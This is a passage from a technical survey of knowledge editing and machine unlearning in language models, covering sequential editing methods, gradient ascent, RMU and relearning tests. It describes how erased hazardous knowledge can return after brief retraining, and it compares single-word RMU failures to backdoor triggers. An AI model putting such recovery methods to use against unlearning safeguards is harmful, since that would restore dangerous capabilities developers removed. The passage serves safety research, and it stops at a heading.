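Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a long sequence of edits worked better when they made the first half beforehand than when they skipped it. This is even harder to reconcile with a memory that simply fills up.

This happened with methods that use what Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the method computes a gradient, which describes how the layer's output should change to make the new answer more probable. It then subtracts the average of all gradients so far and divides each number by its usual spread. Finally, it finds a change to the weights that produces this normalised change in output, with a penalty on large weight changes.

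A calculation shows why subtracting the average could matter so much. Suppose every edit pushes the output for some unrelated key by a vector of length 1, and all these vectors share a common part of length 0.5. After 1,000 edits, the common parts add up to a length of 500, while the remaining parts, if they are unrelated, add up to only √(1,000 × 0.75), or about 27. Removing the common part would eliminate nearly all the disturbance, even though the keys overlap as much as before.

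Ma and colleagues did find that successive changes to the weights were nearly orthogonal with normalisation. They also proposed StableEdit, which starts with some warm-up edits to estimate the averages and corrects for correlations between the numbers in the gradient. The table shows results for Llama 3 on the Wikidata changes, in percent:

| Method | Edits | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated facts |
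|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 24.9 | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| MEMIT | 17,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 17,000 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 20.2 |
| UltraEdit (normalised) | 17,000 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| StableEdit (normalised) | 17,000 | 81.2 | 76.0 | 45.2 |
| UltraEdit (normalised) | 500,000 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| StableEdit (normalised) | 500,000 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 53.8 |

On another benchmark, the normalised methods remained stable for 2 million edits. The edited models scored higher on unrelated facts than the original model. Preserving the original model's knowledge would not raise these scores, so the edits may also have taught the models what the benchmark's answers usually look like.

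Earlier edits seem to help mainly by improving the estimates of the averages, rather than by adding facts to the memory. In one test, Ma and colleagues estimated these averages from 100 examples without changing any weights. The results differed by only about half a percentage point, on average, from those with 2,000 warm-up edits.

The test of removing normalisation is less informative than it seems, because without normalisation the weight changes became so small that the edits had almost no effect. The paper describes the result as a collapse, but in Mistral, another model of similar size, the scores returned to those of the unedited model (39.13% for edited facts, compared with 39.14% before any editing). A fairer test would also increase the step size to compensate. The mathematical argument is limited by its assumption that the gradients' average and spread settle over time. They did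 in the experiments, but might not in a model close to collapse.

Even so, these results contradict the claim that superposition makes collapse inevitable. Half a million edits amount to about 35 for every neuron in an edited layer of Llama 3, so the edits' keys can't all be orthogonal. Whether the resulting disturbances together cause a collapse depends on the size and direction of the changes, which an editing method can control.

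The number of edits was also small compared with what the weights could hold. StableEdit changed seven matrices in Llama 3, with about 411 million weights in total. At 2 bits per weight, these could store about 820 million bits, while 500,000 facts of 20 bits each need only 10 million. The matrices also hold the model's original knowledge, so we don't know how much of this capacity was free. Interference may still explain part of the decline from 81% to 72% between 17,000 and 500,000 edits.

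### Keeping edits outside the original weights

Other methods leave the original weights alone and store edits separately. GRACE keeps a list of keys from edited prompts, each with a new value and a radius. When the model produces a key within the radius of a stored one, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. WISE instead edits a copy of an MLP's second matrix and uses a routing rule to send each question to either the copy or the original.

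Xu and colleagues compared both with their own method, KDE, which also edits a copy but keeps each new change orthogonal to the keys of earlier edits. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, the scores were:

| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (original weights) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| KDE | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

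GRACE avoids crosstalk because it never adds its entries together. But a reworded question usually produces a key outside the stored radius, so the model gives its old answer. A larger radius would catch more rewordings but would also capture unrelated questions. The list of entries also grows with every edit, so searching it takes longer.

WISE handles rewording much better because its copy is an ordinary matrix, but this also makes edits in the copy interfere with each other. After 3,000 edits, the model's accuracy on the first 50 had fallen by 36%. Xu and colleagues give an example in which one edit names the Swan River as the water beside Smith Mountain Dam and the next names the Smith River. When asked the first question again, the model answered "Smithan River". Because the two edits contradict each other, the second should arguably have replaced the first, but the mixed answer shows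 that it did not do so cleanly.

Routing protects unrelated questions only if the routing rule can tell them apart from edited ones. To make this possible, KDE trains the copy both to store new facts and to respond differently from the original. With 2,000 edits, continuing to train for both goals reduced accuracy on edited facts to 0.70, compared with 0.93 when Xu and colleagues left out the second goal. KDE therefore trains for both goals only at the beginning.

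### Is this the same as an overloaded Hopfield network?

The collapse of an edited model resembles that of a Hopfield network. In both, small disturbances from many items add up, and performance falls sharply past a certain point instead of declining steadily. Feedback probably causes the sharp fall in both cases. Old and new items then fail together, and a language model also loses abilities that nobody tried to edit.

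A large Hopfield network fails at a fixed load of about 0.14 memories per neuron, but the limit for edits depends on the method. Llama 2 failed within 100 edits, which is less than 0.01 per neuron in an edited layer, while Llama 3 withstood half a million edits with normalisation. A Hopfield network also ends up with the same weights whether it stores its memories one at a time or all together, because its rule just adds up outer products. MEMIT, however, failed or succeeded depending on whether the edits were made one at a time or all together.

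Another difference is that feedback in a Hopfield network occurs during recall, while the weights stay fixed. In sequential editing, it seems to occur mainly during storage, because the editor makes worse changes when the model is already damaged.

Large weights do no harm in a Hopfield network, because doubling all of them doubles both the signal and the noise, and each neuron responds only to the sign of the total. In a transformer, however, an edited layer's output combines with those of all the other layers, so growth in a few layers can overwhelm the contributions of the rest.

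Limiting the weights prevents collapse in both cases, but Parisi's network avoids overload by forgetting all but its most recent memories. ENCORE limits the size of the changes, and after 10,000 edits Llama 3 still preferred the new answer for 88.8% of the edited facts, so it can't have forgotten most of the early ones.

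## Damage to other knowledge when a fact is erased

In the simplest kind of memory, erasing a fact does less harm than editing one. Erasing only takes something out, while an edit has to write a new answer into the weights, and much of the damage from an edit comes from how strongly it writes that answer.

### Deleting a pair from a linear memory

As we saw, subtracting a pair's outer product, v kᵀ, from a plain sum of outer products deletes the pair. The result is exactly the matrix we would have had if we had never stored the pair, which is the ideal that unlearning aims for. For any other key kⱼ of length one, the output changes by

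−(k·kⱼ) v

Each neighbour therefore loses some of the deleted value, in proportion to the overlap between the keys. This often improves the neighbour's answer, because the lost part was crosstalk from the deleted pair. In the earlier example with three landmarks, the Colosseum's key returned 1 × Rome + 1.4 × Paris because it overlapped with the keys of both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Deleting the Louvre leaves 1 × Rome + 0.8 × Paris, so Rome outweighs Paris and the answer is correct again.

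However, a deleted fact's key still returns a value. If we delete the Eiffel Tower's location instead, the Eiffel Tower's key still overlaps with the Colosseum's, so it returns 0.8 × Rome, which is wrong.

Abdulla and colleagues tested deletion with 1,024 artificial pairs in 1,024 dimensions, using the same three kinds of keys as in their crosstalk experiment. They made 50 separate deletions for each kind and measured how far the output for every other key moved, as a percentage of its length:

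| Keys | Median change | Change for the most similar key | Overlap with the most similar key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.11 |
| With topics | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.38 |
| With topics, centred | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.35 |

None of these deletions changed the answer for any other key, but the percentages somewhat understate the effect on close neighbours. They are relative to the length of the output, which at this load contains so much crosstalk that it is longer than the right value alone. Relative to the length of the right value, the output for the most similar topic key moved by 38% rather than 16%.

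Abdulla and colleagues also have a test that can certify, from the overlaps between keys and between values, that a pair's answer must be right. They proved that deleting another pair never invalidates such a certificate. But with random values like the ones in the deletion experiment, the test certified no pairs, although nearly all the answers were right. The unchanged answers are therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

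When several facts share a value, deleting one can make the answer for another wrong. Suppose the key for a landmark in Paris overlaps by 0.8 with the key for a second landmark in Paris, and by 0.6 with the key for each of two landmarks in Rome. The first landmark's key returns 1.8 × Paris + 1.2 × Rome, so the answer is Paris. Deleting the second Paris landmark removes the crosstalk that kept this answer correct. The key then returns 1 × Paris + 1.2 × Rome, and the answer changes to Rome.

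### Why a trained model has no separate term to subtract

A layer trained by gradient descent is also a sum of outer products. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write its matrix as

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

Here W₀ is the matrix before training, and each x is the layer's input at one point in the training text. The error signal e is the direction in which the layer's output should have moved to reduce the model's error at that point, multiplied by the learning rate. The mathematics dates from the 1960s. Irie and colleagues point out that nothing is ever forgotten in this form, because every training step remains in the sum.

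It seems we could erase a fact by subtracting the right terms, but nobody keeps a list of them. For the second matrix of one MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B, storing each term would take 14,336 + 4,096 numbers. At one term per token, training on 15 trillion tokens would produce about 280 quadrillion numbers, while the matrix itself has 59 million weights. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) built networks that store a new key-value pair for every training example, but tested them on much smaller tasks such as classifying images.

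A complete list wouldn't solve the problem, because its entries are errors, not facts. DiCaprio's citizenship would be spread across the entries from every document that helped the model learn it, and each entry would also contain whatever else the model got wrong at that point.

The errors also depend on what the model had learned before. The simplest example is the delta rule, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes as an improvement on plain outer products. The rule subtracts the value the memory already returns for a key from the desired value and writes only the difference.

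Suppose an empty memory learns about the Eiffel Tower and then the Colosseum in this way. The Colosseum's key already returns 0.8 × Paris, so the rule writes Rome − 0.8 × Paris under it, and the key then returns exactly Rome. If we subtract the Eiffel Tower's term, the Colosseum's key returns Rome − 0.8 × Paris. The matrix still contains a correction for crosstalk that no longer exists, which it would not contain if it had never learned about the Eiffel Tower. This correction somewhat weakens the right answer for any landmark in Paris whose key overlaps with the Colosseum's.

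Language models learn by gradient descent, which makes corrections of the same kind at every step. Even a network that kept all its pairs, like those of Schlegel and colleagues, would therefore contain stale corrections after a deletion. The usual optimisers for language models also rescale the step for each weight separately, so their updates are not exact outer products.

Developers erase knowledge by training the model further with a new objective. The simplest such method is gradient ascent, which runs the original objective backwards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that this doesn't retrace the original training, because the steps of gradient ascent depend on the finished model, whereas the original steps depended on the unfinished model at each stage of training.

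### An older kind of unlearning

Running a learning rule backwards can also be useful when the goal isn't to erase a particular memory. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, used it to improve a Hopfield network's recall. Recall in such a network is flawed because some memories attract far more random starting patterns than others, and because the network can settle into false memories that nobody stored. For example, a network that has learned "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may also recall "Walter, grey".

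Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Start the network in a random state.
2. Let it settle into a stable state, which may be a real memory or a false one.
3. Weaken that state slightly, by applying the storage rule with its sign reversed and multiplied by a small number ε.

They tried this on five memories in 32 neurons, with ε = 0.01. Before unlearning, about three times as many random starts ended in the most accessible memory as in the least accessible one. Unlearning lowered this ratio to 1.4, and far fewer starts ended in false memories. Too much unlearning destroyed the real memories as well.

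The energy of each state helps explain why access becomes more even. States with low energy lie in deep valleys, which also tend to be broad, so a random start is likely to end there. Weakening a state raises its energy. We can work out from the formula for energy that unlearning a state f changes the energy of any state m by

ε (q² − N)

where q is the number of neurons in which m and f agree minus the number in which they differ. In this network, the weakened state itself rises by 9.9. A state that agrees with it in 24 of the 32 neurons rises by 2.2, and one that agrees in exactly half falls by 0.3. The network visits its broadest valleys most often, so it weakens them most. Limiting the size of the weights did not work as well, presumably because it makes no use of which states are easiest to reach.

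False memories were damaged more than this argument explains. Hopfield and colleagues say that only a detailed analysis shows why, but they note that false memories of the kind in the Walter example are typically less stable than real ones.

Hopfield's procedure differs from deleting a chosen item because the network's own dynamics select the target. Each step removes only 1% of the strength of a stored memory, and the purpose is to make the remaining memories easier to recall. Still, the experiment shows that removing something from shared weights can help other memories, and that the amount removed matters. The amount is a similar problem when gradient ascent is used on a language model.

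### Gradient ascent and its weighted form

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. Its loss function is

L = −CE(forget)

so making the forget set less predictable lowers the loss. In practice, developers usually add CE(retain), the ordinary loss on the retain set, to limit the damage.

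One step of gradient ascent on a token in the forget set adds the outer product η g kᵀ to a matrix, where k is the token's key, η is the step size and g pushes the output away from the right answer. The output for any other key kⱼ changes by

η (k·kⱼ) g

This is the same formula as for exact deletion, with η g in place of −v, so overlapping keys spread the damage in the same way. The harm should be greatest for facts with a similar key and the same answer, because g pushes down the output they depend on. Erasing the Eiffel Tower's location pushes its neighbours away from Paris, rather than towards Rome, as an edit moving the tower there would.

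Exact deletion ends when the pair is gone, but gradient ascent has no such end point because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) attributes uncontrolled training and severe damage to the model to this lack of a limit. The linear memory gives an idea of how the damage builds up. Suppose it stores "Paris" for both the Eiffel Tower and Notre-Dame, and their keys overlap by 0.6. Notre-Dame's key returns 1.6 × Paris at first and 1 × Paris after we delete the Eiffel Tower's pair. Subtracting that pair a second time reduces the result to 0.4 × Paris, and a third subtraction reduces it to −0.2 × Paris.

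*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the excess to one factor in the gradient. If p is the probability that the model gives the right token, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so tokens that the model has already forgotten get the largest multiplier. That explanation is incomplete, because the gradient of p itself shrinks as p falls. If z is the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, p changes with z at a rate of p(1 − p). Dividing by p leaves a push of 1 − p on the score, which never exceeds 1 but stays close to 1 even when the token is already very improbable.

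Wang and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each token's loss by p^α, which changes the push on the score to p^α(1 − p) if we treat the weight as fixed during each step:

| Probability of the right token | Gradient ascent | Weighted, α = 0.1 | Weighted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

With α = 1, the push nearly disappears once the token's probability is very low, so the weight works like automatic early stopping. With α = 0.1, the push is still half as strong as in plain gradient ascent when the probability has fallen to 0.001.

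Wang and colleagues measured the harm by taking the inner product of two gradients, one for the unlearning objective and one for the loss on other data. A negative result means an unlearning step makes the model worse on the other data. They erased 5% of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, from Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. With plain gradient ascent, the harm to other data was about as large as the effect on the forget set and followed the same course over the 60 or so steps. Most of the harm occurred between steps 20 and 40, and it was greatest in the early layers. With weighted gradient ascent, the harm was much smaller than the effect on the forget set. Even plain gradient ascent could do more good than harm with careful control of its extent.

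Negative preference optimisation, another widely used method, limits the extent with a loss that has a floor:

L = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

In this formula, p is the probability of a whole passage, p₀ is its probability in the original model, and β is a constant. The loss falls towards zero as the passage becomes improbable. At the start, the gradient with respect to log p is as large as in gradient ascent, but it shrinks as p drops below p₀.

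### Moving the weights or the activations

Weight-divergence regularisation takes a less direct approach. It trains the model on the retain set while rewarding it for moving away from its original weights θ₀:

L = CE(retain) − λ √( average of (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² over all weights )

λ sets how strongly the method favours distance. The forget set doesn't appear in this formula. Instead, the method relies on knowledge fading when the weights move and nothing in the training data refreshes it. Other knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover should therefore fade too.

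Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues introduced this objective for small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They had found that models that stayed close to their original weights were the most likely to regain erased examples after further training. Moving the weights further made the erasure more durable, but the methods that best resisted recovery also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

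Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes what the model computes partway through its layers. On text from the forget set, it pushes the activations at one layer towards a random direction. On text from the retain set, it keeps them close to their original values. If h is the activation vector at that layer, h₀ is its original value and u is the random direction, the loss is

L = |h(forget) − c u|² + a |h(retain) − h₀(retain)|²

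averaged over the tokens in each set. The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and a sets how strongly the method protects the retain set. RMU changes only the MLP weights of that layer and the two before it. In effect, it replaces the values for many keys with the same meaningless vector, which the later layers can't use to produce an answer.

The second term protects the kinds of text in the retain set, but a harmless question can still contain a word from the forbidden subject. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single such word can make a model misbehave. The paper compares these words to the triggers of a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to behave normally until its input contains a secret phrase. We would expect this if the word's key is similar in harmless and dangerous sentences,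 because the layer would then return the meaningless vector for both. Average performance on ordinary text can hide this damage, because most texts contain none of these words.

### Testing entanglement directly

Facts that share more structure inside a model should be harder to separate, whichever of these methods a developer uses. Earlier studies supported this only indirectly, because they compared different forget sets or unlearning methods on the same model, and those can differ in many ways besides entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and methods the same and changed the model.

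The experiment used six transformers, each with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia (about 3.7 billion tokens). The forget set was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences were a separate group of adjacent subjects, and everything else was the retain set.

To vary the entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking, a training method in which biology articles can change only a small reserved part of each layer. One model was trained without masking, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training steps, or for all of them. Unlike the inventors of masking, Wybitul and colleagues did not remove the reserved part afterwards, because they used masking only for its effect on how the model arranges knowledge.

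To check whether the models really differed, they averaged the final-layer activation vectors for 1,024 test passages from each group and measured how well the groups separated. By all three measures they used, more masking moved biology further from the other subjects. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models form two clusters rather than a gradual progression. The retain set and the adjacent subjects also moved apart slightly, although the masking rule was the same for both. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this happened because adjacent articles contain some biology, which masking also affected.

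Next, the researchers applied weighted gradient ascent, weight-divergence regularisation and RMU to every model, using four to six settings per method and five runs per setting. They stopped a run once the model predicted biology text slightly worse than a model that had never read the biology articles, since further losses would reflect general damage.

The fairest comparison is at an equal amount of forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues chose the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means that the typical probability of the right next token had fallen by a third. At that point, they compared how much the loss on other text had risen in the models with the least entanglement and in the ordinary model:

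| Method | Damage to retained text | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight-divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The results are clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where they fall into the same two clusters as the entanglement measurements. For weight-divergence regularisation, the average damage follows the expected order, but the error ranges overlap for both groups of text. With RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the least entangled models, which doesn't fit the trend.

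The difference between methods would be expected if damage spreads through overlapping keys. Weighted gradient ascent and RMU act directly on biology text, and their changes would reach other subjects through those keys. Weight-divergence regularisation moves all the weights, including those that have little to do with biology, so it can damage even subjects that share nothing with biology. Wybitul and colleagues did not test this explanation.

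Unlearning damaged knowledge of adjacent subjects more than knowledge covered by the retain set, as we would expect from those subjects' similarity to biology. The methods also had no text on the adjacent subjects to train on, so nothing protected this knowledge directly. In a deployed model, the knowledge most closely related to dangerous knowledge is often useful for medicine or research, and a retain set of general text would not protect it directly either.

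The choice of method made at least as much difference as entanglement. RMU damaged retained text about 100 times less than weight-divergence regularisation did. Its results for adjacent subjects show no clear order, possibly because the differences are too small to detect. But RMU explicitly protects the retain set, and average loss on Wikipedia text would barely rise if single words triggered a failure. A rise in loss on biology text doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or just has trouble expressing them.

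Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Masking alters the training procedure, which may also change other properties of a model, such as where it stores its knowledge. Masking is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a small group of weights, so the models with the least entanglement probably also had the most localised biology knowledge. Either lower entanglement or greater localisation could make erasure cleaner. Even so, the experiment rules out differences in the forget set or the unlearning method as explanations, and the effect on weighted gradient ascent is large.

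### Overlap at a fixed size

All six models had the same number of weights and trained on the same articles, so the experiment tested overlap rather than load. At the usual estimate of 2 bits per weight, each model could have stored about 500 million bits. Neither capacity nor the amount of text to learn can explain the fourfold difference in damage.

Masking may even have packed biology knowledge more densely into the model. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, but with masking throughout training they could change only the reserved part, which was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, or about 2% of the layers' weights. Biology was still easier to erase from this model than from the ordinary one, which could use all its weights for the subject.

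Erasing a fact from a heavily loaded model could still do more damage to its other knowledge. Having less room might force the model to use more overlapping keys, which would increase entanglement and therefore damage. Testing this would require training models of several sizes on the same text, without masking, and erasing the same subject from each. If load has this effect, the smaller models should show both more entanglement and more damage at an equal amount of forgetting.

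## Why erased knowledge can come back

If unlearning only hides knowledge, anyone who can train the model further may be able to bring it back, which matters most when the subject is dangerous.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge

To check whether unlearning works, developers need to measure a model's dangerous knowledge without publishing that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, compiled about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security to do this. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions only approximate the knowledge someone would need for an attack.

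The benchmark distinguishes three levels of knowledge. The lowest is general science, such as what mitochondria do, which a model should keep. The highest is directly hazardous, such as instructions for producing smallpox. The questions cover the level in between, which includes expert virology and the skills for finding flaws in software. Li and colleagues chose topics that are precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous knowledge. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety rules, because erasing it could do harm. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

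Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but an unlearned model could also score low because it no longer expresses what it knows. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures forgetting by accuracy on the benchmark's biology and security questions.

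### Hidden or removed

A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further and checks whether the erased knowledge returns. The extra training must not teach the erased facts again, since even a model that never knew them could then answer correctly.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved this problem by retraining on some of the erased facts and testing on others. Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer in the training data, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then the information is gone only if

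I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could work out from the unlearned weights which year the training data gave.

The researchers used four sets of facts: the years of historical events, general knowledge, WMDP questions, and the birthdays of invented people. They divided each set into five groups of 157 facts and erased all five from Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Then they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, so learning four groups should not help with the fifth.

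For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true of RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with a retain set. The percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 80% of its advantage over guessing had returned.

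The result was different for the birthdays, which the model had learned in a short extra round of training. They came back after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31% in the same test, so those two methods came close to removing them.

To confirm that the test detects hidden facts, Deeb and Roger also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by training only the second half. Its accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining the model on other birthdays raised its accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%.

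A positive result is therefore good evidence that the knowledge was still there, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it was gone. Deeb and Roger note that a method could pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model instead of removing it.

### Comparison with a model that never knew

Siddiqui and colleagues used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. They erased 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. Training on the retain set, which contained none of those pictures, then raised accuracy on them to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. A model trained from scratch without the erased pictures stayed at about 50%.

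Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, made a similar comparison with language models. They erased invented authors from two Llama 3.2 models and then trained briefly on a mixture of erased and retained text. The table shows how much of the erased answers the models could reproduce, on a scale to 1:

| Method | 1 billion weights: before retraining | 1 billion: after | 3 billion weights: before retraining | 3 billion: after |
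|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the erased authors | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The reference model barely improved, so the retraining was too brief for a model to learn the answers from scratch. The answers that returned in the other rows must have been stored in those models before the retraining.

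Chen and colleagues propose forget–retain pruning, which sets weights to zero if their inputs are active mainly on forget-set text. The method resisted retraining best but reduced the smaller model's general performance to 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the reference model.

On the WMDP security questions, RMU lowered the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights from 58% to 48%. Training on retained text alone brought it back to 55%. Pruning lowered accuracy to 43% and kept it there, but the model also lost 12 percentage points on a broad knowledge test. The pruned model still kept about half of its original advantage over guessing on the security questions.

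### Three possible explanations

Knowledge might come back for any of the following reasons, and more than one may apply.

- **The model is full.** Facts are packed so tightly that erasing anything damages the rest. Developers therefore stop early, before the knowledge is gone.
- **Unlearning only redirects the output.** The model has room to spare, so nothing overwrites the old trace. Training just adds a change that steers the model away from the answer.
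- **The model infers the answer.** The stored fact may be gone, but the model can work it out from other things it knows.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Question | The model is full | The output is redirected | The answer is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does accepting more damage make the erasure last? | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Can facts return that nobody could guess? | Yes, if erasure stopped early | Yes | No |
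| Would a model that never saw the fact also give the answer? | No | No | Yes |

### Do developers stop too early?

Unlearning can fail to remove facts even when it doesn't have to protect other knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing. After retraining, its accuracy on the erased facts was still high. Facts also often came back when the objective gave no weight to retained knowledge.

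The birthday results are also hard to square with this explanation. Llama 3 was presumably just as full in both experiments, yet two methods removed the birthdays almost completely and left the historical dates recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is more superficial and easier to reverse. If so, tests on invented authors would make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

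Stopping unlearning too early can still be part of why erased knowledge comes back. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined models with weights partway between the original and the unlearned ones. Moving from the original weights toward the unlearned ones, the models stopped reproducing the erased text word for word before they lost the underlying knowledge. A developer who stops too soon may therefore only suppress the knowledge. But that could also happen in a model with plenty of unused capacity, and it doesn't explain why much stronger unlearning also failed.

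Erasing knowledge lastingly by pruning can damage the model, as we would expect if this explanation were right. However, the experiment with six models of equal size suggested that entanglement can cause the same damage without a shortage of space.

### How a redirected answer returns

In the linear memory, a change can hide an answer without removing it. Suppose two wordings of a question each return 1 × Paris, and the second has an interference coefficient of 0.6 with the first. A rank-one change at the first wording's key subtracts 1 × Paris there, so that wording no longer returns the answer. The same change subtracts only 0.6 × Paris from the second wording's result, which leaves 0.4 × Paris. If no other answer scores higher, the model still outputs "Paris" for the second wording.

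Silencing the second wording too would take a change 1.67 times as large, with correspondingly more spillover.

Redirection can also explain why training on some erased facts brings back others. The following calculation is our own. Suppose unlearning adds the same unwanted vector s to the output for every key in the forget set, roughly as RMU does. Let the keys have length one and share a common topic direction, so that any two overlap by 0.36. Now retrain on m of the facts until s has disappeared from their outputs. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this, which is also the one gradient descent finds when it trains this matrix alone, removes the following share of s from the output for a fact that was not in the retraining:

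0.36m / (0.64 + 0.36m)

| Facts used for retraining | Share of the unwanted vector removed for other facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 100 | 98% |

Once the vector is gone, the old value appears again because it was still in the matrix. If unlearning had deleted each value separately, retraining would write back only the values for the m facts. The key for another fact would then retrieve a mixture of those values, but not that fact's own value.

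The same reasoning suggests that changes to some weights should last. During training, a weight changes in proportion to the activation of its input. Chen and colleagues point out that training on retained text therefore can't restore a weight whose input is active only on forgotten text. They score each unlearning method by how well its changes target such weights. Among 30 models that had kept their general abilities, this score predicted resistance to relearning much better than the distance the weights had moved did. The score's rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance.

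That qualifies Siddiqui and colleagues' earlier finding that distance from the original weights predicts how durable an erasure is. Both results are compatible with redirection, because a small change leaves most of the old structure in place and a large one may miss the weights that matter.

Siddiqui and colleagues also discuss reports that storing a language model's weights with fewer bits can bring back erased knowledge. They suggest that unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding restores its old value. But in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), neither rounding nor several kinds of prompting restored what the model Yi-6B had forgotten through gradient ascent, though further training did.

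### Looking for traces inside the model

Researchers can also look for leftover information directly. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's final-layer activations whether a question belonged to the forget set, a yes-or-no answer that contains at most one bit of information. They then estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models shared.

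Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, between 0.07 and 0.45 bits of information remained after erasure, compared with 0.002 or 0.003 bits for models trained without the forget set. Gradient ascent left the most information and RMU the least. Models with more leftover information were also easier to restore by further training, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71.

The exact numbers are less certain. The information that unlearning removed and the information that remained should add up to the same total regardless of the method, because the original model is the same. For Llama, however, the totals range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. The audit also measures whether the model treats a question as part of the forget set, not whether it stores the answer. The gap between unlearned and retrained models is large enough to remain despite both problems, but it would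 exist whether developers had stopped unlearning early or only redirected the model's output.

The results for RMU offer a clue to which of these happened. RMU left the fewest traces in this audit, yet RMU models regained the most in the relearning test by Chen and colleagues. The two studies used different models, but redirection would explain both results. RMU scrambles the activations partway through the model, so a classifier that reads the final layer finds little, even though most of the weights that produced the answer are unchanged. Deeb and Roger likewise note that some RMU models can still be made to answer even though classifiers find little in their activations. An audit of activations can therefore prove that knowledge remains but not that it is gone.

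Knowledge can also remain in the written reasoning of newer models. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that standard methods can remove sensitive information from a model's final answers but leave it in the steps that lead to them.

### Which facts leak

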